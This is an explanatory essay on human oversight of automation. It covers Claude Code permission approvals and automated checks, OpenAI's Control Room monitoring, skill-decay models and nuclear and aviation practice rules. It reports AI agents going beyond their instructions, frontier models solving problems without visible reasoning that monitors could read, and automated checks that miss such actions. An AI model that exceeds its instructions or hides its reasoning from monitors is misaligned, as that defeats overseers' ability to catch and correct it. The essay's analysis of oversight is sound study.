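Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% in August. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

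Telling reviewer fatigue from justified trust requires knowing how often people approve dangerous commands. A high overall approval rate doesn't show fatigue by itself, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. They also gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI model that decides whether to block an action.

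| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |

Adding a person to the automated check would have caught only six more commands.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, although people who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed 83% even early in a session. They may not have expected any danger, or may not have understood the commands.

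Real developers could do better than these testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why it would stop asking for permission by default. By its own figures, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit. Some probably just want a different design, but they must be reading the plans to know that. In the shop example, the developer is more likely to ask what will happen to old orders while reading the plan than while reading the fortieth command.

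Experienced users give AI agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of the agent's turns (stretches of continuous work), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

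If so, some of the extra trust is justified. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which suggests that people were following the work. But users have more to interrupt when an agent doesn't stop for approval, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been better at supervising agents from the start. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes experienced users let pass.

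### Who would know when to stop an agent?

A supervisor needs awareness, skill and effective authority, and agents make awareness especially difficult. A supervisor can try to follow an agent by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. So even a supervisor with time to read everything might not learn why the agent left the orders alone.

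Skill matters because someone has to recognise a mistake that looks like competent work. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another struggled even to change a font size because an agent had written the code. Neither had necessarily lost any skill, since the first was new to the language and the second was new to the code.

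Authority is the easiest of the three to build into software. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model running on the company's research computers. It halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent that ran a command every five seconds could complete seven more in that time. Before that decision, someone has to notice the problem, which may take longer.

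Automated systems do much of this work at OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, one monitor reads the model's written reasoning while others track its internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. A person may therefore learn of a problem only after two layers of software have flagged it. The finding about hidden reasoning also applies here, because the first monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

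Control Room also stops the models if Control Room itself fails. The interlock at Fukushima worked on a similar principle, with disastrous results. Stopping a research model is much more likely to be safe, because the model isn't cooling a reactor. But stopping it can't recall a message it has sent or restore a file it has deleted. The developer at the online shop can also stop an agent, probably in less than 35 seconds, but has no team of monitors to tell them when to do it.

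### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs and guard against automation bias. They must be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse what the system does. High-risk uses include hiring and critical infrastructure, so an agent that rejected job applicants would count as high-risk, though the shop's coding agent probably would not.

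The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers overseers' awareness as well as their authority to stop the system, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A company could train its reviewers, show them the system's outputs and let them override anything, and they might still miss six dangerous actions in seven, as Anthropic's testers did. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize such rules for listing what overseers must do with little attention to whether people can do it at every decision.

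### Would automated checks protect people better?

Some companies have concluded that people shouldn't review every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an automated check as an option in March, and the company made it the default for individual and team plans in August. The check receives the user's request and the agent's next action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

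In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar check in Cursor, another coding tool. The check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and returns the reason to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations.

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose which method to use and an AI model graded the harm.

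In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. If an agent attempted ten such actions, and the check's chances of missing them were independent, at least one would get through about 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company says the check does not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

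Limits on an agent's permissions don't depend on anyone's judgement while the agent is acting. If the shop's agent has no password for the live database, it can't delete the customers' records, even if the developer isn't paying attention. Like an interlock, the limit works only while it is in place. A sandbox, which confines an agent to an isolated part of a computer, needs new settings for each new ability. Anthropic notes that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists sandboxes for models in research alongside monitoring and other safeguards.

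People also switch protections off when they get in the way. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled. Frequent, needless permission requests tempt developers to do this, much as false trips tempt plant operators to use a bypass. A check that rarely interrupts developers may therefore protect them better than a stricter one they turn off.

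There is a strong case for using automated checks and narrow permissions to control individual commands. Anthropic's testers were so poor at reviewing commands that a developer's time is probably better spent reviewing the plan and the finished code. But the checks and permissions wouldn't protect the shop's order histories, because changing an email address isn't a dangerous command. Someone who knows how the database works still has to think to ask about the orders.

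Automated checks can also leave the hardest decisions to a person. If Claude Code's check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The user must then decide whether to approve the actions of an agent that the check has repeatedly blocked, in a session they may not have been following.

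## What keeps people able to take over?

When Claude Code's automated check returns a decision to the user, the user needs awareness, skill and authority. A fix usually restores only one of these. Practice would not have helped the captain of Qantas 72, whose sidestick had stopped working, and an override switch doesn't help someone who can't tell that anything is wrong. Engineers can restore authority by changing the equipment, as Boeing had to do with the 737 MAX. Awareness and skill are harder to restore because they fade again.

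### Rules that require practice

The federal rule *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* (eCFR, current to July 2026) requires a US reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified colleague before resuming. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift. The tour is useful because an emergency can send operators out of the control room, as it did at Davis-Besse.

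The minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, less than five hours a week. Operators probably spend most of that time watching a plant that is working normally, which keeps them familiar with it but gives them little practice at emergencies. Gan and Gan explain that other requirements partly fill this gap. Every licensed operator takes an operating test each year and practises specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

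US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This is a low minimum. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged about seven landings in 90 days, and the long-haul pilots still flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues. Landings also give pilots little practice at navigating without the computer or handling failed instruments, the tasks on which Casner's team found the most serious errors.

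The FAA has encouraged more manual flying without requiring it. In January 2013, citing an increase in manual handling errors, it urged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. A joint government and industry group made a similar recommendation that September. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The agency also lacked a good way to find out how often pilots flew by hand, so it couldn't tell whether its advice had worked.

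The reactor rule is stronger because it combines a minimum number of shifts with a test. The studies of pilots support requiring recent practice, but they don't show that seven shifts or three landings are enough. The reactor requirements may change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a broad overhaul of licensing and oversight, which would apply to existing plants. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) lists a planned revision of several parts of the regulations, including the part that contains the shift minimum, though the revision might not change the minimum.

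### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

The practice rules apply to people who run a system, but people who check work need a similar reserve of skill. Gan and Gan call this verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified error without the usual automated checker. They modelled how an organisation decides how much of it to keep.

The model measures how well people and machines separate errors from good work:

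d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good work wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. Counting the good work wrongly flagged matters, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The model then adds up the evidence from three sources:

d′² = B + K + G

B is what people can detect without special training, K is what their trained skill adds, and G is what the automated checker adds. In the illustration, B is 0.25 and reviewers wrongly flag 5% of good work. The table shows the equations' results when skill rises from 1 to 2 with no checker, a weak one (G = 2.25) or a strong one (G = 16).

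| | Errors caught, skill of 1 | Errors caught, skill of 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checker working | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 points |
| Strong checker working | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |
| No checker | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 points |

A strong checker leaves few errors for a skilled person to catch, so extra skill adds almost nothing while the checker works. That skill is still valuable when the checker fails, but the organisation has to pay for practice and training all the time. If the organisation improves the checker, the last bit of training is no longer worth its cost, so it cuts back on training.

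Gan and Gan then calculated what an organisation would do over many periods. Its staff lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. The checker is out of action 20% of the time, in long spells. The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the consequences of missed errors, so its choices don't come from carelessness or from leaving others to deal with its mistakes. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

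| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the organisation gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without special training would. Retraining starts at once, so they make up most of the shortfall within ten periods.

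These results come from a model with invented parameters, not from measurements of a real organisation. They don't show that buying the strong checker was a mistake, because over the long run the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% and the other organisation misses 23.0%. An organisation that cares only about average results is right to let the skill fade, but one that must not fail during an interruption needs a separate minimum for that skill.

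Suppose the organisation in the illustration must always be able to catch at least half of all errors without the checker. With the strong checker, this minimum raises its cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units, which is still less than half its cost with the weak checker, 1.835. The organisation could therefore spend part of what a better checker saves on keeping its staff in practice. It has less reason to do so if others suffer most of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%.

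The result depends on the checker being able to replace human skill. If an expert has to interpret the checker's output, a better checker could make expertise more valuable. Gan and Gan suggest testing this by planting known errors in work that people have otherwise verified, then having staff check it with and without the checker. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced permission requests with dangerous commands. With 100 faulty cases and 100 good ones, an organisation could tell whether its staff were far below a 90% target, but not whether they had lost a little skill since the last period.

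### Training that arrives too late

A promise to retrain people after the checker fails doesn't protect the decisions they make in the meantime. Suppose a task requires a skill level of 1, people keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If staff start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at 1 or above throughout, they must start at

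1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

On the day the checker fails, the people who take over need 37% more skill than the task requires. If training took eight periods, they would need to start with 1 / 0.9⁷, or about 2.09, times the required skill. They could start lower if training already under way would finish in time, or if checking by hand during the interruption kept their skills up.

The reactor rule avoids most of this delay if only a few operators have fallen out of practice, because each can spend 40 hours working under someone who is still current. If the whole staff had relied on the same checker and lost the same skill, nobody would be left to supervise them.

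### Who would pay for the practice?

Singh and colleagues also model a firm that expects skills to fade, but reach a different result. The firm's AI usually does a task better than its workers. Giving a worker more of the task lowers output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. They distinguish the AI's capability (how well it performs when it works) from its reliability (how often it works).

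As the AI becomes more reliable, workers get less practice at handling failures and need to do more of the routine work to stay at the same level. The share of work that must involve them is

γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast skill erodes and φ is how fast people learn. With the values used in their examples (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the share is 63% if the AI fails 35% of the time and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. But a firm with a more reliable AI has less need for a fallback, so it gives workers less practice just when they need more.

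In this version of Singh and colleagues' model, a more capable AI does not change how much practice workers get, because their skill matters to the firm's future output only when the AI fails. In Gan and Gan's model, people also contribute while the checker works, so a better checker can replace them. Gan and Gan's model better describes code review, where a person and an automated checker may examine the same change, while Singh and colleagues' model better fits a system that works alone until it breaks down.

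The result changes again if workers can move to another employer. Singh and colleagues assume that firms pay the same wage for the same skill and compete by offering work that builds skill. Under certain conditions, a more capable AI leads these firms to give workers more practice. But they may give the most practice to highly skilled workers, whereas a firm whose workers can't leave gives the most to the least skilled. Competition for staff could therefore preserve some skill without training the people who most need it.

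A firm can't learn from either model how much practice real workers need. Singh and colleagues mention methods that institutions already use, such as making people handle a minimum number of cases before they get AI, or commit to a judgement before consulting it. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. These could plausibly build skill, but an employer would have to test people without the AI to know whether the methods work.

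### Keeping operators aware

Practice maintains an operator's skills between emergencies, but the operator also needs to know what is happening now. Adaptive automation is meant to help by shifting tasks between person and machine as conditions change. It might take over some monitoring when the operator is overloaded, then hand it back when the workload drops.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. It reports average effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

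| Outcome | Average improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust in the automation | 0.40 | not given |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety, including awareness and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

The safety result is the most relevant to takeover, but it is the weakest of the four results. It combines awareness with other measures, so it doesn't show how much awareness improved. Readers can't check the averages, because Johnson's reference list has only 22 entries, and some of those aren't experiments.

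The timing of the switches seems to matter. Systems that switched in response to the operator's state, such as high workload, did best on average. Those that took over when the operator's performance dropped did worst, and some operators worried about losing control whenever they made a mistake. Each switch also changes who is responsible for what, which could cause the kind of mode confusion suspected on Air Inter 148. Johnson therefore recommends showing operators the current mode and why it changed, and letting them override the change quickly.

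The paper's evidence doesn't support its conclusion that well-designed adaptive automation safeguards skills. None of the studies measured skill over the long term. Only two tested people on manual work afterwards, and one found no difference while the other suggested a slight decline. A system that steps in whenever work gets hard could even take away the practice operators need most.

Another approach is transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is doing and what it is responsible for. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested this with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of interlocks, controllers and other automatic devices that act on individual plant components. This appeared to improve the crews'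 performance. In the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, the benefit did not reappear.

The first two results support Norman's argument for better feedback. They also suggest a remedy for confusion like that at Illiopolis, where the operator probably mistook a working interlock for a jammed valve. The third experiment alone can't establish that transparency never helps with automated procedures, and a different display might have worked. But AI agents are more like the automation in that experiment, because they carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that transparency will help people supervise agents.

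### Practising for the unexpected

Many of these remedies prepare people for situations that someone has already imagined. Hollnagel and Dekker object to engineers treating variation in how people work as a fault to remove. They call it an "indispensable asset", because work never goes exactly as its designers expect and people have to adapt. In one study they cite, hospital staff had to relabel and rearrange a new monitoring system before each heart operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, a step so routine that they called the result the "normal" screen.

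Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish training that restricts people to what a job is supposed to require from training that extends their abilities. Their example is the 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, so those pilots had no chance to develop the skills they would need when MCAS went wrong.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on rehearsing a fixed list of emergencies, but a weaker argument against practice in general, since people usually need to understand a system well to improvise safely. Variation in what operators do can also cause accidents. The operator at Illiopolis was adapting when he attached the emergency hose, and the crew at Three Mile Island were using their judgement when they cut back the cooling.

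Trainers could include unfamiliar faults and check whether operators diagnose them correctly. This may not be enough, since similar training did not seem to help Casner's pilots. Hollnagel and Dekker also suggest asking workers what gets in their way and why they depart from the procedure, which could reveal problems that no exercise would include.

### When takeover should not be the plan

Some emergencies leave too little time for even the best-trained operator to take over. Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself for this reason, and nuclear designers try not to depend on operators in the first 30 minutes of an accident. When staff would not have enough time to respond, an organisation must automate the response or avoid the situation.

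People are also a poor final safeguard when even a few missed errors would be disastrous. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers would need a skill level of 15.5 to catch 99% of errors without the checker. That is about three times the level that the organisation with the weak checker maintains, even though that organisation keeps all its routine practice. If reviewers were allowed to wrongly flag 20% of good work instead of 5%, they would still need a level of 9.8.

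When automation fails, waiting for it to be repaired is often better than having people take over. If an automated code checker breaks down, a company can usually hold back new changes until it works again, so it needs little or no reserve of human skill. The company could also use a second checker, provided the two don't fail together. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but more than 5% if half of each one's misses came from the same faulty reference material.

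A person can also help without taking over. Singh and colleagues note that when one of Waymo's driverless cars meets an ambiguous situation, it calls a remote specialist for guidance. The specialist needs to understand the situation but doesn't have to take control within a second. This works only if the car can wait safely for an answer.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a final rule for advanced reactors in March (Marshall and Camacho, 2026, *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*). According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, the rule introduces a category of "self-reliant-mitigation" plants and allows for smaller staffs and remote operation. If such a plant really can keep itself safe, keeping an operator ready to take over would add little. But the designers of Fukushima's isolation condenser also thought they knew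 which position of its valves was safe. Even a plant with no operator on standby therefore needs someone who can discover that its designers were wrong, and a way for that person to reach the valves.
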